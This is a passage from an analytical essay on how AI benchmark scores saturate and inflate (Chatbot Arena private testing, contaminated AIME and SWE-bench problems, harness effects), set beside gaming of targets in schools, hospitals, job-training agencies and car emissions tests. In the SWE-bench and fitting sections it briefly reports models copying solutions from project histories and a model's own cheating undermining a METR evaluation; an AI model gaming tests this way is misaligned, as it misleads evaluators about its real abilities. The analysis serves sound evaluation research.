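Akhtar and colleagues divided by √n in the standard error, instead of the usual n, so that a few very large benchmarks wouldn't dominate the results. With the usual formula, the index for Math-500 would be only 0.14, which they class as low. The scores of o3 and Claude Opus 4 still wouldn't differ significantly on a conventional test, so calling Math-500 saturated is reasonable. But the total of 29 depends heavily on the formula. When they switched to n, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although their ranking changed little.

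The index also can't distinguish between a test that models have mastered and one on which they are all stuck. LiveBench, which its organisers update regularly to avoid contamination, had an index of 0.99 even though the best models scored only about 79%.

Older benchmarks were somewhat more likely to be saturated. Of those more than five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those released in the previous two years. This trend was not statistically significant by itself, but age was one of the two most consistent factors in a regression that included many properties. The figure for young benchmarks is better evidence of speed, because those that were saturated had stopped separating the leading models within two years. The effect of age may be larger than it looks, since the study required up-to-date leaderboards and so probably missed old benchmarks that developers had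 abandoned.

The other consistent factor was the number of questions. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because of the formula for the index. If the same five scores on Math-500 came from 5,000 questions, the index would fall from 0.92 to 0.76 without any change in the models. Larger tests can detect smaller differences, but the result doesn't show that developers take longer to master them.

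Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. One example was ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests. In slides for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) describe its first version as a test on which models were stuck until a breakthrough. That version has since come close to its ceiling too. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 97.5%.

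Keeping test questions private seemed to make no difference to saturation, but only 4 of the 60 benchmarks did so. If two of those four were saturated, the true saturation rate for private benchmarks could be from about 7% to 93%. Secrecy is meant to stop models from scoring well without being able to do the task, and saturation is a poor measure of whether it works because a private test also saturates once models can do the task.

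### How fast scores rise

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best model scored about 5% on its 50 problems. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

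The two scores come from different versions of the test. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and the corrected Tier 4 has 43 problems. The errors may have lowered the early scores, but not by much. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible, a score of 5% would mean solving only about 9% of the remaining problems.

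AI scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive environments that people can solve, rose even faster. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a best score of 0.5% at release in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

The ARC-AGI-3 score rose by 30 points in about four months and then by 33 points in six weeks, but the underlying capability may have improved at a steady rate. Epoch AI models a benchmark score as an S-shaped function of a model's capability. Scores stay near zero for weak models and near 100% for very strong ones, and change quickly only in between. If the curve is logistic, steady progress raises the log-odds of success by the same amount each month. The log-odds were −5.3 in March, −0.8 in July and 0.5 in September, an increase of roughly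 1 per month in both periods. Three scores from two companies can't prove that progress was steady, but they are consistent with it.

Epoch AI combined results from about 40 benchmarks and 200 AI models in a single statistical model, because a benchmark is informative only while AI models score in the middle of its range. The statistical model also explains why a 60-point gain can take months on one benchmark and years on another, even if the underlying capability grows at the same rate.

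Some scores rise much more slowly. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) presents a benchmark based on recently published systematic reviews of medical research. Its main score, F1, combines how much of a model's answer is correct with how much of the review's conclusions the answer covers. The best score was 0.337 at the benchmark's release and 0.411 in September 2026, for GPT-6.1 Sol. The other six new models tested that month scored between 0.299 and 0.324, below the best score at release. The organisers keep adding reviews, so the two sets of scores may not be based on exactly the same questions.

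This contrast is weak evidence that developers improve fastest on fixed and popular tests, because current training may do less for the skills the health benchmark measures than for mathematics.

### Publishing the best of many versions

Chatbot Arena ranks models by human votes. A visitor writes a prompt, reads two anonymous models' answers and picks the better one, and the site converts the votes into ratings like those used in chess. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models. They found that the site let a few large developers test many versions privately and publish only the best one. Meta tested 27 private versions in a single month before it released Llama 4.

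As in best-of-n sampling, choosing the highest-scoring version raises the published rating even if all the versions are equally good. The highest of 27 independent, normally distributed scores is on average 2.0 standard errors above the mean. A model with 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents has a standard error of about 6 rating points, so choosing the highest of 27 scores adds about 13 points on average. That corresponds to a predicted win rate of 51.8% against an identical model.

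The lift is small but can still determine the order of closely ranked models. Collecting four times as many votes halves it. Singh and colleagues suggest a limit, such as three private versions at once, which would cut the lift from 2.0 standard errors to 0.85.

Meta's versions were probably not all equally good. If their true ratings and the noise each had a standard deviation of 6 points, the top-rated of the 27 versions would lead the average by about 18 points. Half of that lead would reflect visitors' real preference for that version, and the other half would be noise. The noise half disappears if the published rating uses only votes cast after the selection. Private testing therefore does lasting damage to the ranking only if the earlier votes still count or visitors' preferences are a poor proxy for quality.

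Developers can also train on the data they collect from the arena. Singh and colleagues raised the share of arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70%, and its win rate on ArenaHard, a test with prompts from the arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. This increase of 26 percentage points is the paper's widely quoted relative gain of 112%. The result shows that arena data help on arena-like prompts, but not whether the model improved at other work or learned to help people rather than only please them.

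Developers had very unequal access to the data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that one of their own models appeared in fewer comparisons than expected. They disclose this. Their main figures come from counts of models and comparisons that other researchers could check.

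In December 2024 the arena's operators promised to show models at a consistent rate, partly because of questions from Singh and colleagues, the researchers believe. The researchers still saw differences afterwards. In April 2025 the operators said they would tighten their policies, after Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 that was tuned to people's preferences and differed from the one it released. The operators rejected the main charge in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They replied that they had described private testing publicly and that one developer's decision to submit more models wasn't unfair to the others. This answers the complaint about secrecy better than the statistical one, because a rule that is open to everyone still favours whoever submits the most versions.

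### Fresh questions

Testing models on a new test of the same kind gives a more direct estimate of how much of their score comes from fitting the old one. The early results were reassuring. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt two image-recognition tests by following the original procedures. Accuracy on the new ImageNet test was 11 to 14 percentage points lower, but the models ranked in nearly the same order, and improvements on the old test came with even larger improvements on the new one. If years of tuning had mainly fitted the old images, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy. Accuracy probably fell because the new images were slightly harder.

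Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and hidden test scores in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions. They found little sign of serious overfitting, even though participants could submit repeatedly and see their public scores. Developers evidently don't act much like an attacker who uses a test's scores to work out its answers.

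Language models added the problem of contamination, in which test problems appear in the training data. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang and colleagues wrote a new set of problems, GSM1k, to match the popular GSM8K benchmark. Some families of models scored up to about 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while the leading models of the time showed very little drop.

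*VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) automated this kind of comparison. A language model turns each problem into three parts, which are a template, a program that picks new values and a program that computes the answer. The template must reproduce the known answer when given the original values. The researchers tested 16 models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the original problems and the variants. AIME is an American mathematics competition for school students, and Beyond-AIME is a harder, less widely used problem set.

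| Benchmark | Original problems | New variants | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.9% | 95.2% | +0.4 |
| Beyond-AIME | 58.3% | 57.3% | −1.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 79.2% | 72.1% | −7.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 84.5% | 70.3% | −14.2 |

All 16 models scored lower on the variants of both AIME papers than on the originals. The drop was twice as large for the 2024 paper, which had been in circulation a year longer. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models were familiar with the original problems. In one example, a model solved a problem about a square grid, then carried over a feature of that solution to a variant where it no longer applied.

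Scores on Beyond-AIME hardly changed after the same process replaced the numbers in its problems. This is good evidence against the objection that new numbers can make a competition problem harder because its writers chose values that give a neat solution. The score changes on the two AIME papers were also similar to each other, and the result held when two other language models wrote the variants.

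The small number of problems is a more serious weakness. Each year's AIME has only 30, so the fall of 14.2 points is about four problems and the fall of 7.1 points about two. The published confidence intervals describe variation between models, but all 16 models answered the same 30 problems. If two of the 2024 problems happened to become much harder when rewritten, every model's score would fall, and the difference between the years could disappear. Cheng and colleagues suggest a better test that compares an old AIME with one published after every model's training data ended.

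Even if the gap between the original problems and the new variants is taken at face value, most of the score carries over. If a developer's models had started at a hypothetical 10% on AIME 2024 and risen to 84.5%, they would have gained 74.5 points on the original problems and 60.3 on the new variants. By this measure, about four-fifths of the gain would be real and a fifth would be score inflation. The real share stays above three-quarters for any starting score below about 27%.

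Score drops varied widely between developers. MiniMax M2 lost 29.0 points on AIME 2024, twice the average. GLM-4.6 tied for fourth on the original problems but came twelfth on the variants. Inflation can therefore change a ranking a lot even when it explains only a small part of the general rise.

### Fresh tasks in other fields

Changing the values in an old problem can't show whether an ability extends to different work. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, went further with CORE-Bench, a test in which AI agents try to reproduce results from scientific papers using the published code and data. When scores on its hardest version approached the ceiling, the researchers read the agents' logs to find out how they had succeeded.

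They found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20, such as answers already present in the files. Many of these faults had been hard to spot earlier because weaker agents never got far enough to encounter them. After correcting or removing the affected tasks and adding ten new ones, they had 39 tasks. The best agent still solved all of them and the next several solved 97.4%, so the high scores didn't depend on the shortcuts.

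Nadgir and colleagues also built 19 tasks, mostly from fields that the original benchmark didn't cover, including physics, engineering and economics. Two of the 12 agents they tested solved every task, and the lowest score was 84.2%. This is strong evidence that developers had not just fitted their agents to the original papers, though the sets are small. The researchers removed faulty tasks partly by examining those that agents had failed, which is a sensible way to find mistakes but can raise scores, because a faulty task that agents passed would attract less attention.

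A small randomised experiment measured something closer to the true objective. People reproduced results from 20 machine-learning and social-science papers, either alone or with an agent's help, and the help cut the time they took by about half. The actual saving was probably larger, because a fifth of the sessions without an agent reached the three-hour limit.

### Broken tasks and remembered answers

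The record of SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, shows more fitting and more measurement error. The benchmark contains 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects. A model has to change the code so that it passes tests the model can't see. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI notes that the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and asks whether the models or the test caused the slowdown.

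OpenAI had experienced engineers examine the 138 problems that o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts, and the engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests accepted only one way of fixing the bug. In one case, the tests imported a function called get_annotation, a name that wasn't in the bug report, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. Other tests checked for features that the report didn't include.

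These flaws affect about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved everything else would score about 84% unless it guessed or already knew the missing details. The best score was 80.9%, which left only about three points to gain honestly. The slow rise in the score is therefore weak evidence of how fast coding ability was improving.

Some models could supply the missing details. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called edit_only, and the model's written reasoning included roughly which version of the software had introduced it. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the whole six-month rise. Memory could have produced a large part of that rise, though not necessarily all of it, because earlier models may have solved some of the same problems.

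OpenAI also used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems, over up to 15 turns each. Each model could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the task for some problems, probably because the projects are public and developers commonly train on public code.

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where its first checks found fewer and milder signs of memorisation. The Center for AI Safety announced a similar move for its dashboard in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. By July, OpenAI had withdrawn its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. An independent audit described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* estimates that 15% to 24% are unsolvable.

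The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models cheated by copying solutions from the projects' histories.

SWE-bench Verified was OpenAI's preferred coding benchmark for 18 months, and its successor held that place for about five. Others used both benchmarks for longer, and Epoch AI still publishes SWE-bench Verified scores with the label "Flawed". Many of the second benchmark's faults were there from the start, and better models and closer scrutiny revealed them sooner, so its shorter life doesn't show that developers adapted faster.

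### One model, two scores

The software around a model, often called a harness or scaffold, controls what the model sees, which tools it can use and what it remembers between steps. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the ARC Prize Foundation's standard harness, and 99.9% on the same day with a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. The foundation treats the 62.7% score as comparable between companies.

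The weights were the same in both tests, so extra training can't explain the 37-point difference. The lower score may underestimate what customers get, because they can use those features too. But a harness designed by the company being tested may also suit that test unusually well. Running the same harness on unrelated long tasks would help to decide between these views. If the harness improved those results about as much, it would be a general advance.

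GPT-5.4 solved 51.3% of the corrected CORE-Bench tasks with one harness and 94.9% with another. Claude Opus 4.6 solved every task with the harness that gave GPT-5.4 the lower score, so that harness can work well with a different model. Developers can therefore raise a score as much by matching the harness to the model as they might by training a new generation of models, and in far less time. People who compare scores from different harnesses may mistake this gain for a rise in the model's ability.

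### Real improvement or fitting to the test

The argument that developers mostly improve real ability depends on how well their gains carry over to new questions. Models keep most of their AIME scores on new variants of the problems, and agents that saturated CORE-Bench also do well in other fields. ARC-AGI-3's organisers don't publish the environments used for official scores, so models can't remember the solutions. Developers of image classifiers reused the same test sets for years, and their progress carried over almost completely to new ones. People also finish a real task in half the time with an agent's help, which fitting to a benchmark would not achieve.

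The opposing case is that fresh tests measure only the narrowest kind of fitting. New AIME problems keep the same format, with a short statement and a single number as the answer. A developer who trains on huge numbers of such problems may improve at everything that looks like AIME and at little else, and a new AIME exam would not reveal this. Even the narrowest kind of fitting accounted for 14 points of models' scores on AIME 2024, and memorization accounted for up to 6 points on SWE-bench Verified. Developers also choose which tests to report and which harness to use, and METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol shows that a model's own cheating can make its score almost meaningless.

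Both sides can accept most of the numbers, because they disagree about how far an ability must carry over before it counts as real. Saturation rates and rising scores can't settle this. The most informative data come from three comparisons, which test increasingly broad carry-over. Comparisons between old and new questions favour real improvement, by roughly four to one on AIME 2024. Comparisons between fields also favour it, but they depend on a few dozen tasks. Only one small experiment here compares people who work with the model and people who don't, so the broad claim that benchmark gains reflect equal gains in useful work remains mostly untested.

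A published measurement can also lead to an improvement that wouldn't otherwise have happened. In 2018 the American magazine Consumer Reports found that Tesla's Model 3 needed 152 feet to stop from 60 miles per hour, among the worst results in its class. In response, Tesla changed the braking software, and the car's stopping distance became better than average for its class. Drivers want a shorter stopping distance, so Tesla had little room to raise the score without helping them.

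Tests can also change who wins an argument inside a company. When Consumer Reports began to rate headlights, engineers at car manufacturers thanked its staff. The engineers had been losing arguments to designers who wanted better-looking lamps, and the ratings gave them a commercial reason for brighter ones. A benchmark for honesty or careful coding could help an AI company's safety staff in the same way, as long as the score closely tracks the quality it is meant to measure.

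### What makes developers faster or slower

Developers adapt faster when they get feedback sooner. They can run a public benchmark such as Math-500 on every version of a model, whereas a rating on Chatbot Arena requires thousands of votes. Singh and colleagues found that models from OpenAI or Google appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, about ten times the highest rate for the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. At those rates, a large company gets an equally precise rating in about a tenth of the time and can start on the next version sooner.

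If developers only pick their best submission, the top score rises slowly with the number of submissions. Testing 270 equally good versions instead of 27 raises the average lift from 2.0 to 2.8 standard errors. Extra submissions raise it much more when each score guides the next attempt, as the theory of test reuse predicts, or when the versions differ in quality. Limits on private testing would reduce the part of the lift due to luck but would also slow honest experimentation.

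Data that resemble the test seem to have a larger effect. Arena data more than doubled the win rate on ArenaHard, and in Cheng's comparison, scores fell sharply only on the two benchmarks that were both hard and widely circulated. GSM8K had circulated even more widely, but its problems were so easy for the 16 models that familiarity could hardly help. Exposure therefore inflates scores most on tests that models can't yet solve reliably without it.

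Commercial stakes are the hardest influence to measure. Chatbot Arena affects press coverage and sales, which gives a company an obvious reason to prepare 27 versions of a model. But in Akhtar's sample, benchmarks that appeared in more developers' reports were not noticeably more saturated, and the link between citations and saturation was not significant after accounting for the benchmark's age. Citations and appearances in reports are crude measures of how much money depends on a score. Stakes may also affect real effort and fitting equally, which would change how fast scores rise but not how much of the rise comes from each.

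Benchmark organisers can respond by replacing questions faster than developers learn them. Cheng and colleagues converted existing maths problems into a form that can generate new variants at almost no cost. The conversion cost about $100 for all 1,319 GSM8K problems and about $11 for each AIME problem. They also produced harder versions of 14 saturated AIME problems. The top four models scored within 1.4 points of each other on the originals but were 11.5 points apart on the harder versions. The method works only where a program can calculate the answer, which excludes most writing, advice and open-ended research. For those tasks, people still have to write and grade new questions, which can take longer than developers need to train the next model.

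## What schools, hospitals and agencies show about organisations

Schools, hospitals and public agencies have worked to numerical targets for much longer than AI developers have. Many of these targets began or changed on a known date, so researchers can compare results before and after that date, or between places with and without the target.

### Why effort moves to the measured task

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom published a model of workers who have several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. The workers' time is limited, so rewarding one task leads them to spend less time on the others. If the unmeasured tasks matter enough, the employer may do best to pay a fixed wage with no bonus.

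Suppose a teacher has ten hours a week to divide between a skill that the test covers and one that it doesn't. Let h hours on a skill produce √h units of learning, so that each extra hour adds less than the one before. A teacher who values both skills equally maximises √h₁ + √h₂ and spends five hours on each. A bonus that doubles the value of tested learning changes the sum to 2√h₁ + √h₂. At the best split, an extra hour is worth the same on either skill:

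1/√h₁ = 1/(2√h₂), so h₁ = 4h₂

The teacher now spends eight hours on the tested skill and two on the other. Learning of the tested skill rises by 26%, learning of the other falls by 37%, and total learning falls by 5%. This happens even though nobody has cheated and the score accurately measures the tested skill.

A bonus may also persuade the teacher to work longer. With the same four-to-one split, total learning returns to its old level when the teacher works 11.1 hours instead of ten, and any time beyond that is a net gain. Whether a target does harm therefore depends on how much effort it adds and how much it diverts. The model describes how the teacher eventually divides their effort but doesn't cover how long that takes.

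### When a school district changes its test

Hoff (2000) reported in Education Week that scores on American state tests follow a regular cycle. They begin low, climb fast for about two years, stay flat for several more and then slip. A new test starts the cycle again. Researchers call this the *sawtooth effect* because a graph covering several tests looks like the edge of a saw.

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, tested whether pupils learn more when test scores rise. A large, poor urban school district in the United States had replaced its commercial achievement test after 1986. Four years later, the researchers gave the old test to 840 third-grade pupils in 36 schools. The table shows the median school's mathematics result in grade equivalents, where 4.3 is the score of a typical pupil three months into fourth grade.

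| Test | 1986 | 1987 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old test | 4.25 | | 3.83 |
| New test | | 3.7 | 4.3 |

The official score fell by more than half a school year when the test changed, but had fully recovered by 1990. Much of the recovery came between the first and second years of the new test. Meanwhile, scores on the old test, which teachers no longer had a reason to prepare their pupils for, had fallen by about four months.

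Part of the initial drop occurred because the new test used harder national norms, set seven years after the old test's. On comparable norms, the old test's 1990 result is 3.7 instead of 3.83. A similar correction to the 1986 result would leave about four months of the drop to be explained by unfamiliarity with the new test.

The corrected figures also suggest that the six-month recovery in scores between 1987 and 1990 was almost entirely score inflation. The median school scored 3.7 on the new test in 1987, when it was unfamiliar, and 3.7 on the old test in 1990, when teachers had stopped preparing students for it. The comparison is rough because the two tests differ and the results cover only one grade in one district.

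Koretz and colleagues checked whether pupils had made less effort on a test that didn't count. They gave another sample a parallel form of the new test, with different questions of the same kind, a few weeks after the official one. The results differed by no more than one month. Pupils scored seven months lower in mathematics on a test with the same content but other question formats. This figure is adjusted for the test's difficulty, which the researchers estimated using two other districts.

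Reading scores recovered more slowly. The median dropped from 3.8 to 3.0 when the test changed and rose by only one month over the next three years. Schools that recover quickly from a test change in one subject may not do so in another.

Richard Phelps argues in *Source of Lake Wobegon* that the evidence for blaming high stakes is thin, and that much of it comes from this one study of an unnamed district with unnamed tests. He blames lax test security instead. The parallel form is some evidence against that explanation here, because pupils who had seen the official questions in advance should have done clearly worse on new ones, though practice from the first test could have hidden part of the difference.

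Scores can also rise for reasons that have little to do with teaching. Linn (2001), in *Assessments and Accountability (Condensed version)*, lists outdated norms, repeated use of the same test forms and the exclusion of weak pupils, along with narrow teaching to the test.

### Exam reform in England

England replaced its school-leaving exams with the GCSE, which pupils first took in 1988. According to Newton's *What is the Sawtooth Effect?*, a report for the exam regulator Ofqual, the share of English results at grade C or above rose from 44% in 1988 to 58% in 1994. In mathematics it rose from 37% to 47% by 1993. Both shares then levelled off. They had been fairly stable under the previous exams.

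Examiners were supposed to set grade boundaries so that a grade always stood for the same level of attainment. If they succeeded, pupils in England had improved a great deal in five or six years. Newton doubts that pupils improved that much, because teachers at first lacked past papers and experience of the new exam, and both accumulate whether or not pupils understand the subject better. Nobody gave these pupils a second test, so we can't tell from the grades alone whether he is right. Benjamin Cuff (2016), in later work at Ofqual, estimated that adjusting to a reformed exam usually takes about three years.

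### Gains in Texas that a national test did not match

Texas fully introduced a state test called TAAS in 1994. Pupils had to pass it to graduate from high school, and the results affected how teachers and headteachers were evaluated. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared TAAS with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of pupils and has no consequences for their schools.

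From 1994 to 1998, white fourth-graders improved in reading by 0.31 standard deviations on the state test and 0.13 on the national one. Black and Hispanic pupils improved by as much as 0.49 on the state test but by 0.15 on the national one. If the national test is a fair measure of reading, only about 30% to 40% of the gain was real. Reading scores also rose across the country, so the state's testing policy may not have caused even that part.

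On the state test, black and Hispanic pupils also appeared to be catching up with white pupils. On the national test, the gap was larger and had grown slightly. Klein and colleagues suspect that schools with many poor and minority pupils spent more time on test preparation. They add that some pupils may have reached the top of the state test's scale, which would narrow the gap artificially.

The state published the questions after each year's exam and wrote new ones for the next, but the new questions looked much like the old ones, so the test evidently remained predictable. Some schools hired outside contractors to prepare teachers and pupils for it.

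Mathematics is a partial exception. Fourth-graders in Texas improved by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations on the national test, well above the national trend but still less than on the state test. The national mathematics figures run from 1992 to 1996, so half of that period came before the full introduction of TAAS. An earlier study by Grissmer and others at RAND, the research organisation where Klein worked, had praised the state's progress. Texas could have made real progress and still have reported several times as much, so the two studies need not conflict, although Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* presents them as directly opposed.

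### Cheating in Chicago classrooms

Teachers can also raise scores by changing pupils' answers. Jacob and Levitt (2002), in *Rotten Apples*, searched the answer sheets of Chicago pupils in grades 3 to 7 from 1993 to 2000. They looked for classes whose scores jumped in one year and fell back the next, and whose answers showed odd patterns, such as identical blocks of correct answers. At least 4% to 5% of classrooms had serious cheating in a given year. To test their method, the researchers altered three answers for a quarter of a class. The method caught fewer than 4% of these cases, so it would have missed most small-scale cheating.

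In 1996 Chicago began to put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached the national norm in reading. It also began to hold back pupils in certain grades who scored too low. In classes one standard deviation below the average, probation raised the rate of cheating on a given test by 0.43 percentage points and the policy of holding pupils back raised it by about 0.65, compared with an overall average rate of 1.1%. Classes one standard deviation above the average, where the pressure had not increased, showed no significant change, as Campbell's law would suggest.

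Before the reforms, cheating teachers more often altered the answers of stronger pupils, but afterwards they shifted to weaker pupils, whose results now decided probation and promotion. The data end four years after the first reform, so this shift took less than four years.

Cheating had almost no effect on the city's average. Jacob and Levitt calculate that even if every extra case had raised a class's reading scores by two school years, the average would have risen by about a hundredth of a year. In the district that Koretz and colleagues studied, the new test overstated students' attainment in mathematics by about six months relative to the old one. Ordinary test preparation can therefore distort an average far more than cheating does, because many more teachers do it.

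*Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) reports a retest of more than 100 Chicago classrooms that supports its method for detecting cheating. Scores fell sharply in the suspected classes, while classes whose gains were equally striking but not suspicious kept them.

### Job training and the date of a report

Under a 1982 law, American job-training agencies received bonuses if enough trainees had jobs when they officially left the programme. An agency could wait up to about 90 days after training ended to record a trainee as having left. Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke studied the results in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (2004).

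Agencies tended to report trainees immediately if they had jobs and to wait if they didn't, in case they found work. Suppose 55 of 100 trainees have a job when training ends, and nine more have one at some point in the next 90 days. By choosing when to report each trainee, the agency can report an employment rate of 64% instead of 55% without improving its training. Agencies also had reason to save bad results for a year in which they had already met the target or had no chance of meeting it.

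Agencies could adapt in this way every year by changing only their paperwork, but Courty and Marschke found that such behaviour reduced the benefit of the training itself.

In *A General Test for Distortions in Performance Measures* (2008), the same researchers compared how closely a measure was related to the programme's real goal before and after the measure was rewarded. They found evidence that the relationship weakened. An official who picks the measure that was most closely related to the goal in the past will therefore tend to overestimate how well it will work as a target.

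### Waiting times in English hospitals

From 2001 the British government gave English hospitals annual star ratings that depended heavily on waiting times. Managers of hospitals with no stars risked losing their jobs. The share of patients in emergency departments who waited more than four hours fell from 23% in 2002 to about 5% by the spring of 2004.

In *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood collected evidence of gaming. Some patients had to wait in ambulances outside, because the four-hour waiting target applied only from when they entered the department. Ambulance services were meant to reach 75% of the most urgent calls within eight minutes, and inspectors found that about a third had altered their recorded response times to meet the target. An eye hospital in Bristol met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments,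 which had no target, and at least 25 patients lost some of their sight. The Bristol case is close to Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, because a measured and an unmeasured task competed for the same doctors' time.

These cases don't show how much of the overall improvement was false. Carol Propper and colleagues, in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (2010), compared England with Scotland, which had a similar health service but didn't threaten managers in the same way. Waiting times for planned treatment fell in England relative to Scotland. The researchers found no sign that hospitals had achieved this by neglecting less closely monitored care or by sending patients home in worse health.

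The two accounts are compatible. Bevan and Hood documented particular abuses, some severe, and pointed out that nobody had audited the figures systematically. Propper and colleagues estimated an average effect for planned treatment, which could easily fail to reveal a harmful practice at a few hospitals. Waiting time is also close to what patients want the target to improve, so the easiest way to improve the number is often to treat people sooner. A multiple-choice test measures what parents want from a school less directly.

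### Cars in the laboratory and on the road

European car makers had to report fuel use and carbon dioxide emissions from a fixed laboratory test. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, compared those results with drivers' actual fuel use in a series of reports called *From Laboratory to Road*. The table gives its estimates of how far fuel use on the road exceeded the official figure. A stricter test replaced the old one from 2017, and the last two rows come from a later ICCT study of German drivers' records.

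| Year of the car | Test | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Old | about 8% |
| 2013 | Old | 38% |
| 2014 | Old | 40% |
| 2015 | Old | 42% |
| 2016 | Old | 42% |
| 2017 | Old | 39% |
| 2018 | New | about 8% |
| 2022 | New | about 14% |

The gap grew fastest after about 2008, as European countries began to tax cars by their official emissions and the European Union prepared binding limits. Official emissions of new cars fell from about 170 grams per kilometre in 2001 to 120 in 2015. Adding the gap gives on-road emissions of about 184 grams in 2001 and 170 in 2015, so roughly a quarter of the official reduction occurred on the road.

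Manufacturers could legally prepare a test car with low-resistance tyres or a fully charged battery, and could tune engines for the speeds in the test. These practices caused only part of the gap between test and real-world fuel use, since the test also left out ordinary uses of fuel such as air conditioning. The new test made the gap much smaller, but the gap then grew by about 1.6 percentage points a year, compared with an average of 2.4 under the old test from 2001 to 2015. The figures for the two tests come from different groups of drivers, so the difference in growth rates is uncertain.

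### What set the pace

How quickly organisations adapted depended strongly on what people had to change. A training agency only had to choose a date, and a Chicago teacher could alter answer sheets in an afternoon. But teachers needed two or three years to learn a new exam. Car makers needed even longer, partly because they redesign a model only every few years.

Even modest stakes changed behaviour. Jacob and Levitt found more cheating in weak classes in Chicago, although the city had not yet closed any elementary schools under its probation policy. A target without consequences can have little effect for years. The ambulance target was set in 1996, but many services came close to meeting it only once it counted towards their star ratings.

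Small obstacles also reduced cheating substantially. Chicago classes that combined two grades took two different tests, which made it harder for teachers to fill in answers, and these classes were 65% less likely to show cheating. Teachers who supervised their own pupils' test were about 50% more likely to cheat. Jacob and Levitt recommend outside supervisors, which would be cheap but would not prevent narrow teaching.

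Predictable tests helped both schools and car makers. Teachers in England could see from past papers what to expect, the Texas test kept its format, and engineers knew the laboratory driving cycle second by second. The evidence that organisations learn from one another is weaker. Cheating in a Chicago school in one year predicted cheating there in later years, but one headteacher or test coordinator could have been responsible throughout.

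Frequent redesign limits the damage, though less than one might expect. Suppose score inflation grows steadily to six months over the first three years of a test and then stays there. If each new test resets it to zero, the average inflation depends on how long a test stays in use:

| Years between new tests | Average inflation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 month |
| 3 | 3.0 months |
| 6 | 4.5 months |
| 12 | 5.3 months |

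Replacing the test every three years only halves the problem. Linn recommends new, high-quality tests every year, adjusted to keep scores comparable, but concedes they are expensive. In Texas, new questions each year in a familiar format clearly didn't reset score inflation to zero. A regulator who keeps the same test for many years is like the leader in strategic classification.

### How common gaming is

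Researchers often study a place because its results already look suspicious. Klein and colleagues examined statewide data after seeing that, in 20 Texas schools, a school's average score on the state test was almost unrelated to its averages on three other tests. Texas was also famous for its extraordinary gains. In fourth-grade reading, gains on the state test exceeded gains on the national test by roughly 0.09 to 0.17 standard deviations every two years. The average gap across US states is about 0.05, so the Texas results overstate the typical problem by a factor of about two or three.

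Selection can also lead studies to underestimate gaming. Many districts refused to take part in Koretz's study because of the political risk, and those with the most inflated scores had the most to lose. Estimates also miss any gaming that leaves no trace in the records.

Jacob and Levitt avoided much of the selection problem in Chicago by searching the records of nearly all classrooms instead of starting from complaints. Cheating was far from rare, but more than nine in ten classrooms showed no sign of it. In the 2002 retest, classes picked at random kept their gains.
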